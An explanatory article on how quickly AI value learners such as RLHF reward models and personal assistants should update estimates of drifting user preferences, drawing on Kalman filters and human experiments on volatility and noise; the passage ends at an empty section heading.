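# How Fast AI Systems Should Update When Human Preferences Change

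## What should set the speed of learning

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or words and then acts on its estimate. Examples include recommender systems, chatbots that learn from human ratings, and personal assistants that keep a profile of their user. People's preferences change over time (researchers call this preference drift), so a value learner needs a rule for how far each new piece of evidence should move its estimate.

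Over six months, a user has nearly always wanted short answers from an assistant, but this week the user has asked three times for long ones. The user may have started a new job and need the detail from now on, or this may just be an unusual week. An assistant that switches to long answers at once will serve a user with stable preferences badly after any unusual week, while an assistant that keeps giving short answers may spend months following a preference the user no longer has. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) describes the same difficulty using a bakery. A customer who bites into a poor pastry cannot tell from the taste whether the baker had a bad day, in which case the shop's long record still counts, or the shop has hired a new chef, in which case most of that record is worthless.

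### Learning preferences as if they stood still

Many chatbots learn how to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and use these preferences to train a reward model, a function that scores an answer by how much people would probably prefer it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores.

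The usual reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. During training, each recorded comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

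The formula doesn't account for dates, so a comparison from two years ago affects the scores as much as one from yesterday. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. Lambert traces this practice to the engineering problems for which reinforcement learning was developed, where a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward, and observes that human preferences "constantly drift". Personalization methods often fail to account for change too. According to *SPRInG* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to individual users, the static approach trains a small add-on to the model on one snapshot of the user's history and then freezes it.

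Developers can retrain on fresh data, but someone still has to decide how much of the old data to keep, and that decision sets how fast the system updates.

### The Kalman filter

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because anyone who tracks a moving object with an imperfect instrument has to decide how much to trust each reading. Their standard solution is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960 and was used in the moon landings. In *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, Piray and Daw (2021) start from this filter to build a theory of how people and animals learn, and their version of it can be written in four lines.

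Suppose the preference is a single number, such as the length of answer the user wants. Two kinds of randomness stand between the learner and that number. Volatility, v, measures how much the true preference changes from one observation to the next. Stochasticity, s, measures how much single observations scatter around the true preference, because of moods, slips and odd questions; most people would call it noise. Both are variances. At each observation the filter computes:

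- Prediction error: d = o − m
- Learning rate: a = (w + v) / (w + v + s)
- New estimate: m′ = m + a × d
- New uncertainty: w′ = (1 − a) × (w + v)

Here o is what the learner has just observed and m is the estimate it held beforehand, so d is the surprise. The variance w is the learner's uncertainty about the true preference after the previous observation, and v is added to w because the preference may have changed since then. The learning rate a is the fraction of the surprise that the learner adds to its estimate. When a is 0, the learner ignores the observation, and when a is 1, it replaces its old estimate with the observation.

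In the second line, higher volatility raises the assistant's learning rate because the old estimate is more likely to be out of date. Higher stochasticity lowers it because each observation carries less information. When drift and scatter are both normally distributed and the learner knows v and s, no other method gives a smaller average squared error.

The second and fourth lines don't include the observation, so for given v and s, the filter's learning rate follows a fixed course whatever the user does. A large surprise gets the same fractional weight as a small one. This is correct under the filter's assumptions but rather worrying when they don't hold. *SPRInG* describes real users' preferences as drifting gradually, which suits the filter, but some changes are abrupt, such as a bakery getting a new chef.

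### The long-run rate and the half-life of evidence

The learning rate starts high, because the learner knows little, and falls as observations accumulate. If preferences drift, it soon levels off at a value that can be derived in two steps of algebra.

From the second line, 1 − a equals s / (w + v + s). Putting this into the fourth line gives w′ = a × s, so the uncertainty left after any update is the learning rate times the stochasticity. Once the filter has settled, w no longer changes from step to step, and a × s can replace w in the second line. Dividing top and bottom by s, and writing q for volatility divided by stochasticity, leaves a = (a + q) / (a + q + 1), or

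a² + qa − q = 0, which gives a = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, arrive at the same equation. The right learning rate depends only on the ratio q, so a user whose preferences change quickly but whose signals are very noisy can call for the same rate as a user whose preferences change slowly and whose signals are clean. Möller, Manohar and Bogacz (2022), in *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia*, show that when noise is much larger than drift, the long-run rate is close to the square root of q. Volatility then has to quadruple for the right rate to double.

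The long-run rate also fixes how quickly old evidence fades. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that the settled filter is a weighted average of everything observed so far, in which an observation j steps old has the weight a(1 − a)^j. Each step of age therefore multiplies the weight by the discount factor 1 − a. The half-life of evidence, the number of steps after which an observation has half its original weight, is ln(½) / ln(1 − a). (The equivalent formula in *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) gives the time after which the weight has fallen to about 37%; the half-life is 0.69 times as long.)

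Two imaginary users, both with a stochasticity of 1, illustrate this. The calm user has a volatility of 0.01, so q is 0.01, the long-run learning rate is about 0.095 and evidence has a half-life of about 7 observations. The volatile user has a volatility of 1, which raises the learning rate to about 0.62. The half-life is then less than one observation, so each new request cuts the weight of the previous one by more than half. If the estimate stands at 100 words and the user asks for 300, the assistant should move its estimate to 119 words for the calm user and 224 for the volatile one.

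The half-life is measured in observations, but drift presumably depends on time. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) handles this for chess players and sports teams by letting the drift variance grow in proportion to the days since the last match. The same method would suit an assistant. If the calm user normally appears once a day and then stays away for 30 days, the volatility for that gap is 0.30 instead of 0.01, and the learning rate for the first request after the break is about 0.28, three times its usual value.

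### What a wrong rate costs

Suppose the learner uses a fixed rate that does not suit its user. Its error after an update has two parts: a share 1 − a of the old error plus any new drift, and a share a of the latest noise. Squaring and averaging gives the long-run mean squared error of any fixed rate:

mean squared error = ((1 − a)² × v + a² × s) / (a × (2 − a))

The formula gives four numbers, one for each combination of the two rates and two users. These numbers are calculated without measuring anyone's behaviour.

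| Learning rate | Error with the calm user | Error with the volatile user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.095 | 4.57 |
| 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Using the fast rate on the calm user multiplies the error by almost five, and practically all of that error comes from following noise. Using the slow rate on the volatile user multiplies the error by more than seven, practically all of it from lag. A learner with no memory, which uses only the latest observation as its estimate, has an error equal to the stochasticity, which is 1 in both cases. The fast learner still has a smaller error than this with the calm user, but the slow learner's error with the volatile user is four and a half times as large.

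A learning rate that is too high can never cause more error than the stochasticity, because at worst the learner adopts each new observation as its estimate. When the rate is too low, the error from lag grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. But the limit on error at high rates holds only while observations are noisy but unbiased evidence of what the user wants. It disappears if someone feeds the learner observations to shift its estimate, so value learners should not err on the fast side by default.

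Möller and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a learner that predicts rewards. They held the drift constant, varied the noise, and tried a range of fixed learning rates. The best rate fell as the noise rose. So a developer who picks one rate for all users will serve some of them badly, unless the users are much alike.

### The floor on uncertainty

Since w = a × s, with stochasticity at 1 the learner's remaining uncertainty settles at 0.095 for the calm user and 0.62 for the volatile one, the same figures as the errors at the right rates. It goes no lower, however many observations the learner makes. Without drift, averaging n observations leaves an uncertainty of s / n, which falls to about 0.095 after ten or eleven observations. Five years of logs on the calm user therefore give an assistant about as accurate an estimate of what that user wants today as ten or eleven independent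 observations of someone whose preference never changed.

If volatility is set to zero, the equation for the long-run learning rate gives a = 0. A filter that begins with no information then uses learning rates of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which makes its estimate the ordinary average of the observations, and its uncertainty shrinks toward zero. This is ideal if the user's preference never changes. If the preference changes abruptly after 200 observations, the average needs another 200 to get halfway to the new one, whereas the filter with the calm user's rate needs about 7. Worse, the average's calculated uncertainty stays low throughout, even while its estimate is wrong.

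The Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models has the same property. Duffield and colleagues point out that when a rating system treats each player's strength as fixed, uncertainty about that strength collapses to a single point over the player's career, which they consider unrealistic. Chess ratings dropped this assumption long ago. The Elo system takes the result of a game (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), subtracts the probability of a win implied by the old ratings, and multiplies this prediction error by a constant learning rate to update the rating. A later system, Glicko, also tracks the uncertainty of each rating and works much like a Kalman filter for wins and losses. Setting the drift to zero in a model of this kind gives the static Bradley–Terry model.

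The mathematics for drifting pairwise preferences exists, but most reward models don't use it. Applying it to them is harder than applying it to chess ratings. A chess federation keeps one number per player, while a reward model computes its scores from text with a large neural network, and it is not obvious which of the network's millions of weights should be treated as uncertain again when a user's taste changes.

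*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) offers one solution for a smaller system, which picks the best of several language models' answers for a given user. Such a system tracks how much evidence it has about each feature of an answer and tries unfamiliar options where it has little. In the standard design, every observation reduces uncertainty and nothing raises it, so the system stops exploring where it has become confident, even if preferences later change. The two Amazon researchers found that, after a shift in preferences, predictions about helpfulness, factuality and fluency were most wrong for the users who cared most about those qualities, and stayed that way as training continued. Their remedy compares each prediction error with a running average of that user's recent errors. When the new error is larger, the system raises its uncertainty about the features involved in proportion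 to the square of the error. A cap keeps the uncertainty from rising above its starting level.

The researchers tested the method on 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, after artificially shifting some users' preferences. With moderate drift, it scored 4 percentage points higher than always choosing the current favourite. Models that did no learning after deployment did worse than picking answers at random, scoring 0.480 against 0.537. Methods that let all evidence fade at the same pace trailed by 3 to 10 points, since a user who begins to want longer answers still cares whether they are true. One person may therefore need several learning rates, which qualifies everything above about a single rate. Because the researchers created the drift themselves, the experiment does not show how often real users' preferences change. The trigger is also loose. It fired in roughly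 40% of interactions, and a good part of that must have been ordinary noise, since errors often exceed their own recent average.

In neural network training, "learning rate" means the optimizer's step size, which sets how far each round of training shifts the network's weights. Lambert suggests trying values from 0.000001 to 0.00005 in one exercise. At any of those settings, a reward model trained on shuffled comparisons treats old and new ones the same. Step size does affect how quickly a system replaces old lessons if it trains continuously on data in the order it arrives, because larger steps overwrite those lessons sooner. Even then, there is no simple way to convert a step size into the fraction of a prediction error that a learner should accept.

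### A second level of learning

So far we have assumed that the learner knows v and s, but no real assistant does. Its developers could give it fixed values, but it would perform worse, as the table shows, whenever those values were wrong. It could instead estimate volatility from experience, as it does the preference. Bruckner and colleagues describe hierarchical learners of this kind, which have separate learning rates for the preference and for volatility. When prediction errors are larger than its current values imply, the learner raises its estimate of volatility, and the second line of the filter then raises the learning rate for the preference. Both fall when the errors shrink again.

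A learner set up for the calm user should have an average squared prediction error of about 1.1 (w + v + s). If the user is in fact volatile, the average rises to about 6.6. The learner should easily detect that difference, but it could mistake the cause. The average would also be 6.6 if the user's true preference were as calm as ever and stochasticity had risen from 1 to about 6.2, say because several members of the household had started using the account. The right learning rate is 0.62 with a volatility of 1, but about 0.04 with a stochasticity of 6.2, so in the second case the learner should slow down. If it attributed the errors to volatility instead, its learning rate would be about sixteen times too high.

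## The gambling experiment that linked learning speed to volatility

Hierarchical learners estimate volatility from their own errors and set their learning rate to match. *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, a 2007 paper by Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, provided the first direct evidence that people learn this way too. It reported on a gambling task with a stable phase and a volatile one. Like a value learner, participants in such experiments track a hidden quantity through noisy observations. The researchers know the quantity's true value and measure how fast the participants update.

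### Choosing between blue and green

Eighteen people, aged 18 to 32, chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. One colour was correct on each trial, and picking it won the points shown on it, which moved a bar toward prizes of £10 and £20. Blue was worth a random number of points between 0 and 100, and green was worth 100 minus that number. The researchers told participants that the points followed no pattern, so they only needed to learn how likely blue was to be correct. Someone who put that chance at 75% should still have picked green whenever it offered more than 75 points. The researchers could therefore use the choices to infer how strongly a person believed in a colour, as well as which colour they favoured.

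In the stable phase, which lasted 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase, which lasted 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Nine people played the stable phase first, and nine played the volatile phase first. The noise hardly differed between the phases. An outcome that is blue with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.19 at 75% and 0.16 at 80%. A clear difference in learning speed should therefore come from the volatility.

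As a benchmark, Behrens and colleagues programmed an ideal learner that starts with no knowledge of the odds and estimates three quantities at once:

- r, the chance that blue is correct. Between trials, r moves to a new value drawn from a distribution centred on the old one.
- v, the volatility, which sets the width of that distribution.
- k, which sets how far v itself can move between trials.

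After each outcome, the learner applies Bayes' rule, raising the probability of every combination of r, v and k that made the outcome likely and lowering the probability of the rest. It carries only these probabilities forward, so it doesn't need to store past trials. Its learning rate follows from how uncertain it is about r, rather than being set by hand, and that uncertainty grows with the volatility it infers.

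After 120 stable trials, this learner was confident that the odds of blue were 75% and would stay there. The odds then dropped to 20%. Fifteen trials later, the learner still split its probability between a real change and a run of bad luck. After another 25 trials, it had settled on the new odds, but it now allowed for further changes, so it would have reacted faster to the next one.

The researchers measured participants' learning rates by fitting a simpler model to their choices. This model moves its estimate by a constant fraction of each prediction error. They used the later part of each phase, when the ideal learner's volatility estimate was steadiest. Participants had higher learning rates in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first (t = 2.91 with 17 degrees of freedom, p < 0.005). Behrens and colleagues plot the average rates on a scale from 0.05 to 0.3 but do not state their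 values. Those limits correspond to half-lives of about 13.5 and 2 outcomes. The ideal learner's rate, estimated the same way, was within one standard error of the human average in each phase.

They also tested how well three models predicted individual choices. The "close" trials in the table are those where the expected winnings from the two colours differed by less than five points, so guessing would be right half the time.

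| Model | Learning rates fitted to the choices | All trials | Close trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate per person | 18 | 85% | 69% |
| One rate per person and phase | 36 | 86% | 73% |
| Ideal learner | 0 | 87% | 76% |

In the data from Behrens and colleagues, people's average learning rates rise with volatility by about the right amount, and a learner whose rate can change from trial to trial predicts their choices slightly better than one whose rate is constant within a phase. Neither result shows that people compute volatility, so the data support less than the paper's conclusion that people estimate volatility and use it "optimally". *Humans adapt their anticipatory eye movements to the volatility of visual motion*, an experiment on a different kind of prediction, warns that a good fit supports a model's assumptions about the task but provides little evidence about the calculations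 in the brain.

The fitted learning rates also depend on how people combine odds with points. Behrens and colleagues assumed that people multiply the two, with an adjustment for each person's attitude to risk. A later review, *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, describes several experiments in which people added them, and one in which the weights given to odds and points shifted with volatility. If volatility changes both the weighting and the learning, fitting a model based on multiplication may misattribute some of one effect to the other.

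### The signal in the anterior cingulate cortex

In a second experiment, Behrens and colleagues scanned 20 people's brains during a shorter version of the task, with 60 stable trials and 60 volatile ones. They dropped two people because of faulty data. For the other 18, they ran the ideal learner on the outcomes each person had seen to estimate volatility on every trial, then looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with that estimate.

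Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, followed the volatility estimate only while participants were looking at the outcome of a trial, which is when a learning rate has its effect. Ten other factors, including reaction time, the size of the prediction error and the difficulty of the choice, could not explain the signal. People with a stronger signal had higher learning rates, and differences in the signal accounted for about 27% of the variation in those rates.

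This last result concerns each person's average learning rate over both phases, so it does not show that people with a stronger signal adjust their rate more when volatility changes. People clearly made that adjustment in the first experiment, but it was only a trend in the scanner, where there were far fewer trials. Behrens and colleagues also point out that their data do not necessarily implicate the region in computing or storing volatility.

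Later findings conflict on what the region does. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* reports that a more recent study traced its activity in volatile conditions to prediction errors in general. The evidence is more consistent for the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. Researchers infer its activity from pupil width, which Silvetti, Seurinck and colleagues (2013) found followed both volatility and learning rate in *The influence of the noradrenergic system on optimal control of neural plasticity*. The location of this activity is of little use to someone designing a value learner. The scans would matter more if they proved that people keep a volatility estimate, but anything that varies with volatility, such as the recent size of errors, could produce a similar correlation.

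### Two faster models

The ideal learner works by brute force. After every outcome it recalculates probabilities over a grid with five dimensions, which is implausible for a brain and expensive for an assistant that tracks many preferences. Mathys (2011), in *A Bayesian foundation for individual learning under uncertainty*, introduced a model that later work calls the hierarchical Gaussian filter. It replaces the grid with a few short update equations that approximate the exact answer. In its usual form it has three levels:

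- Level 1 is what the learner observes, such as blue or green.
- Level 2 is a hidden tendency, x₂, which can be any number. An S-shaped curve turns it into a probability, so that 0 means 50% and larger values mean that blue is more likely.
- Level 3 is another hidden number, x₃, which controls how far x₂ moves between trials.

Each level drifts at random, and the top level sets the step size of the one below:

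variance of the step in x₂ = e^(κx₃ + ω)

The exponential keeps the variance positive whatever value x₃ takes. The constant ω sets a baseline, and κ sets how strongly the top level affects the middle one. With κ = 1 and ω = −3, the variance is 0.05 when x₃ is 0, 0.14 when it is 1, and 0.37 when it is 2. For continuous observations with a stochasticity of 1, a Kalman filter with those variances would have long-run learning rates of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.45.

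The filter learns x₂ and x₃ as it goes, but not κ, ω or ν (the variance of x₃'s steps). Researchers either fix these parameters and the starting values in advance or fit them afterwards to a participant's choices. By contrast, the ideal learner of Behrens and colleagues estimates k, its counterpart to ν, from the outcomes. A designer who uses the hierarchical Gaussian filter in an assistant therefore has to decide, before the system has any data on a user, how readily it should revise its estimate of that user's volatility.

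The approximations can also fail. Piray and Daw (2020), in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, ran the filter on 1,000 simulated data series that followed its assumptions. In 82 of them, it produced a negative variance, which is impossible. In the rest, its typical error was 21% larger than that of a slow, nearly exact method.

Their alternative, the volatile Kalman filter, keeps the four lines of the ordinary Kalman filter and adds a rule for the volatility:

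v′ = v + λ × (c − v), where c = (m′ − m)² + w + w′ − 2(1 − a)w

Here c is the learner's estimate of the squared change in the true quantity since the previous observation. The learner cannot see that change, so it starts from the squared movement of its own estimate, (m′ − m)², and adds terms for its uncertainty about where the true value was and where it is now. The rule has the same form as the one for the preference itself, with c − v as the prediction error about volatility and λ, between 0 and 1, as the learning rate for volatility. When λ is 0, v never changes and the model reduces to the ordinary Kalman filter.

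The volatile user from the earlier examples has a volatility and a stochasticity of 1. If λ is 0.1, a prediction error of 0.5 lowers the volatility estimate to 0.99, an error of 2 raises it to 1.13, and an error of 4 raises it to 1.59. Even the error of 4 raises the learning rate for the next observation only from 0.62 to 0.69. On simulated data that matched the new filter's assumptions, its error was 2.7% larger than that of the nearly exact method. The filter gains this accuracy by giving up flexibility, since it is limited to one level of volatility. It also takes the stochasticity as given.

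Piray and Daw found a stranger problem with the hierarchical Gaussian filter. When outcomes are binary, such as blue or green, as they are in most of these experiments, its learning rate tends to fall as its volatility estimate rises. They simulated 500 series with occasional reversals and fitted both filters to them. The average correlation between learning rate and estimated volatility was −0.74 in the hierarchical Gaussian filter, while in the volatile Kalman filter the two rose and fell together almost perfectly. Because of the S-shaped curve, the hierarchical Gaussian filter's uncertainty about x₂, and with it the learning rate, shrinks most when the estimated probability is near 50%. After a reversal, the estimated probability passes through that region just as the volatility estimate is climbing.

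The finding holds for the learning rate on x₂, where the filter does its updating. If learning speed is instead measured by how far the predicted probability moves for a given error, both filters speed up after a reversal. But they do so even with the volatility estimate held constant, so this speed-up isn't a response to volatility. Researchers who fit the filter to blue-or-green data and attribute faster learning to its volatility estimate may therefore be wrong.

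Piray and Daw also compared the filters on real choices from two earlier experiments. The volatile Kalman filter best described 37 of 44 people in the first and 102 of 161 in the second. In the second, an ordinary Kalman filter came next, best describing about 30% of people. These people learned more slowly as they gained experience and did not respond to volatility. That experiment had fewer reversals, so they may have had less reason to respond to it.

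### Drift and sudden jumps

Both filters model the hidden quantity as drifting, although in the blue-and-green task it jumped. Behrens and colleagues built a second ideal learner that models jumps, and its predictions of people's choices differed from the first learner's on only 9 of 580 trials. The task could hardly have distinguished drift from jumps, because when blue is correct 80% of the time, green is still correct on one trial in five, so no single outcome can show that the odds have changed.

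A single observation can be far more surprising in the prediction tasks that the neuroscientist Matthew Nassar and his colleagues developed. Participants predict each number in a series before it appears. The numbers scatter around a mean that stays constant for a while and then jumps without warning. Researchers can calculate a learning rate for every trial by dividing the change in a participant's prediction by the prediction error.

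A learner that expects jumps should treat a large error differently from a small one. Bruckner and colleagues use the term relative uncertainty for the part of the total uncertainty about the next observation that comes from the learner's imperfect estimate. In the Kalman filter this is the learning rate itself. Call it u, and let Ω be the probability, given the latest observation, that the mean has just jumped. If it has, the old estimate is worthless and the learning rate should be 1. If it has not, the rate should be u. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

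a = Ω + (1 − Ω) × u

Suppose the observations are directions on a circle, scattered around their mean with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. On each trial there is a 1 in 16 chance that the mean jumps to a random direction, and u is 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives a learning rate of 0.11 for an error of 10 degrees, 0.30 for 30 degrees and 0.88 for 40 degrees. A Kalman filter with the same u would use 0.1 for all of them. After a jump, the new estimate rests on a single observation, so u is ½ for the next one, then ⅓, then ¼, as long as no further jump seems likely. The learning rate rises sharply at the jump and falls within a few trials, whereas the volatile Kalman filter's learning rate rises a little and stays higher for longer.

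A recent pair of online experiments tested whether people apply the right assumptions to sudden and gradual change. Sixty players tried to catch beams from a star by placing a paddle on a ring around it. The average direction of the beams jumped occasionally for 30 players and drifted on every trial for the other 30. Learning rates rose steeply with the size of the error in the jump group, while players in the drift group weighted small and large errors more equally. A model based on jumps fit all 30 players in the jump group better than a model based on drift, while the drift model fit 27 of the 30 players in the drift group better.

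The researchers had told the players which kind of change to expect. People can evidently use such information, but the experiments don't show whether they could have worked it out without being told. An assistant isn't told, and its users' preferences probably change both suddenly and gradually. If it expects only sudden changes, it will learn too little from the small errors that are the only sign of a gradual one.

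### Later tests of the volatility effect

Pulcu and Browning (2017), in *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards*, tested whether people have one general estimate of volatility or a separate one for each thing they learn about. Thirty people chose between two shapes. On every trial, a win of 15 pence and a loss of 15 pence were each placed independently under one of the shapes, so both could be under the same one. In one block of 80 trials, the locations of both the wins and the losses were volatile. In another block only the losses were volatile, and in a third only the wins were. People learned faster from wins when the wins were volatile and faster from losses when the losses were. If they had used a single estimate of volatility, both learning rates would have risen or fallen together. This is another reason to give an assistant several learning rates for each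 user.

People also seem to remember how fast to learn in a particular place. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2025) had 50 people fish for crabs at six spots around an island, in 60 visits of ten casts each. At two spots, the crabs gathered somewhere new on each visit but stayed close together, so the first catch showed almost exactly where to fish. At two others, they gathered near the same place every time but scattered widely, so the first catch gave little information. The remaining two were in between. The researchers balanced these differences so that the average first error was the same size at every spot.

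Participants still moved their cage further after the first error at the spots where catches were informative than at those where they were not (p = 0.003). They must have learned this on earlier visits, because the current visit had given them no clue. The evidence for gradual learning is weaker, because a direct test did not confirm that the difference grew in the second half of the session. The researchers report the same overall pattern in a second group of 53. In the first group, the best-fitting model gave each spot its own starting learning rate, then adjusted it according to recent errors. This model fit better than a Kalman filter, which suggests that people follow a rougher rule than the ideal one.

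The adjustment also varies from person to person. Piray and Daw cite a study in which anxious people changed their learning rate less when volatility changed.

### Could imprecise thinking produce the same behaviour?

These experiments show learning rates that suit the volatility, but they don't directly show anyone estimating it. Findling, Chopin and Koechlin argued in 2021 that a much simpler process could produce such learning rates. In their model, which *Antifragile control systems in neuronal processing* summarises briefly, the brain makes random errors when it updates a belief, and larger updates bring larger errors. Human perception is similar in that, under Weber's law, people misjudge a heavy weight by more grams than a light one.

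During a stable period, the learner's beliefs hardly move, so the errors are tiny and it can build up confidence. After a reversal, its beliefs move a long way, and the larger errors make it less certain, so it needs less contrary evidence to change its mind. It adapts quickly when the world is changing and slowly when it isn't, without representing volatility. Findling and his co-authors reported that this model explained people's choices in volatile tasks better than models that estimate volatility.

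The earlier model comparisons don't resolve this challenge. Behrens and colleagues tested their ideal learner only against constant learning rates, and Piray and Daw's candidates did not include an imprecise learner. An imprecise learner could also produce Pulcu and Browning's result. If the errors grow with each update, beliefs about volatile wins would have larger errors than beliefs about stable losses, and the two would adapt at different speeds. The crab-fishing result is harder to explain with an imprecise learner. People arrived at a spot with a learning rate suited to it before their errors there could differ from those anywhere else, so they must have stored something about the spot. However, they stored how informative a catch was, and the experiment did not vary how often the crabs moved during a visit.

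*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, a 2023 follow-up, found that how imprecisely people learn varies between conditions. Versions of the model in which the learner adjusts its learning rate to allow for its own errors fit worse, so the errors seem to affect beliefs directly, without people taking them into account.

The dispute is about brains, and a designer can choose either mechanism. But developers would have to add random errors to software on purpose, and those errors would make an assistant's model of its user less accurate after every large update. Developers can log, inspect and limit an explicit volatility estimate, which seems a good enough reason to prefer it.

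### What a designer can take from these experiments

The volatile Kalman filter shows that a system can estimate volatility with one extra line of arithmetic per observation, but collecting enough data is harder. The ideal learner needed about 40 outcomes to regain its confidence after the first reversal, and an assistant that receives one informative signal a week would take nine months to collect that many. For most preferences of most users, the starting values will therefore matter more than the updating rule. The crab-fishing experiment suggests that a system could learn from many earlier users how fast each kind of preference tends to change, and start each new user at that rate.

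The experiments do not establish how fast an AI system should update, because none of them measured how volatile or noisy anyone's preferences were. The participants were in the position of the AI system, and their learning rates of 0.05 to 0.3 suited coloured rectangles whose odds flipped every 30 or 40 trials.

The tasks also have correct answers. Behrens and colleagues could say what an ideal learner would do because they had set the odds themselves, and every trial ended by revealing which colour was right. An AI system gets no comparable feedback after a user asks for a longer answer. Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2023) studied how people value delayed rewards that fluctuate. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, they suggest that their model of volatility could cover changes in appetite or fashion tastes, but they varied only objective amounts, such as the price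 of wheat.

The experiment also differs from an AI assistant's situation in timescale. The blue-and-green task had 290 trials, and the session in the scanner took about 40 minutes. In that time, a participant could see several reversals and learn how often to expect them. An assistant has hardly any chance to learn how often to expect changes from someone who changes career twice in 20 years.

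## Experiments on telling real change from noise

The gambling experiment varied volatility and kept the noise almost constant, so its participants could treat extra surprises as a sign of change. An assistant can't assume that extra surprises mean a person's preferences have changed, because its errors may also grow when several people begin to share one account.

### The order of the errors

A learner that keeps the calm user's rate of 0.095 has an average squared prediction error of 6.6 both with the volatile user and with a shared account whose stochasticity is 6.2. It can't tell these cases apart by the size of its errors, but it can by their order. A learner that is too slow for a moving preference lags behind it, so if the last request was for more words than expected, the next one probably will be too. On a shared account, one such request hardly helps predict the next.

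For a learner with a fixed rate a, the covariance between one prediction error and the next is

covariance = (1 − a) × g − a × s

where g is the average squared gap between the estimate and the true preference just before an observation. The first term is positive because the learner closes only a fraction of the gap, and the rest turns up again in the next error. The second term is negative because a noisy observation drags the estimate off course, which pushes the next error in the opposite direction. With the volatile user, g is about 5.6 and successive errors have a correlation of 0.75. With the shared account, g is about 0.37 and the correlation is −0.04. At the ideal learning rate the two terms cancel, so a learner can check its rate by testing whether its successive errors are uncorrelated.

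With this check, a learner can quickly discover that it is updating far too slowly, but it has to infer noise indirectly, from large errors that show no positive correlation. In a sample of 20 errors, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.75 would soon stand out. Detecting one of −0.04 would take many hundreds of errors.

Piray and Daw base their 2021 model on the same property, which they describe in terms of the observations. Volatility adds to the covariance between successive observations, while stochasticity adds only to their variance. Because correlation is covariance divided by variance, volatility raises the correlation between successive observations and stochasticity lowers it.

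### Two explanations for one surprise

Unlike the volatile Kalman filter, the 2021 model estimates stochasticity as well as volatility. Exact calculation is impractical, so Piray and Daw use a particle filter, which keeps a large set of candidate pairs of v and s. Each pair has its own copy of the Kalman filter's four lines. After every observation, the particle filter gives more weight to pairs that made the observation probable and less to the others. It also shifts every pair slightly at random, because volatility and stochasticity may be changing. The learner's estimates are weighted averages over all the pairs.

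Volatility and stochasticity can each explain the same surprises, so evidence for one weakens the case for the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. For example, if an assistant knows that three people share an account, an odd request is weaker evidence that anyone's preference has changed.

An error in one estimate therefore causes an error in the other. Piray and Daw simulated damaged versions of their model that held the estimate of either stochasticity or volatility small and constant, and so attributed all the surprise to the other factor. The version that couldn't estimate stochasticity learned faster as noise increased, rather than ignoring the change. The version that couldn't estimate volatility learned more slowly as volatility increased.

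The table uses the imaginary users from earlier to show how large this reversal can be. It gives long-run learning rates for a learner given both variances and for two learners that estimate only one. The volatility-only learner fixes stochasticity at 1, and the stochasticity-only learner fixes volatility at 0.01. Each adjusts its one free estimate until the average size of its errors matches what it predicts.

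| Learner | Calm user (v = 0.01, s = 1) | Volatile user (v = 1, s = 1) | Shared account (v = 0.01, s = 6.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both | 0.095 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Volatility only | 0.095 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Stochasticity only | 0.095 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On the shared account, the volatility-only learner estimates volatility at about 9.5, when the true value is 0.01. The mistake reinforces itself, because a higher learning rate lets more noise into the preference estimate and so makes the next prediction errors larger. The mean squared prediction error rises from 6.6 to 11.4, and the preference estimate has a mean squared error of 5.2, compared with 0.24 at the right learning rate. The stochasticity-only learner does even worse with the volatile user, falling so far behind that its mean squared error is about 25, compared with 0.62 at the right rate.

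Piray and Daw use the model to reconcile two old findings about animals. In one experiment, rats learned that a moderate shock followed a tone, and the researchers then made the shock stronger. Rats that heard the tone a few times without any shock just before the change learned about the stronger shock faster, so surprise seems to speed up learning here. But when rewards stop, animals that were rewarded after only some presentations of a cue take longer to give up on it than animals that were rewarded every time. In the model, a sudden break in a regular pattern raises the volatility estimate, while steady irregularity raises the stochasticity estimate.

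Rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, show something like the reversal. Healthy rats learned faster if the pattern of signals and rewards had changed than if it had not, while damaged rats learned more slowly if it had changed. If the damage had only removed the response to volatility, the change should have made no difference to the damaged rats. But Piray and Daw already knew these results when they built the model, so it still needed a new test.

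### Chasing an invisible bird

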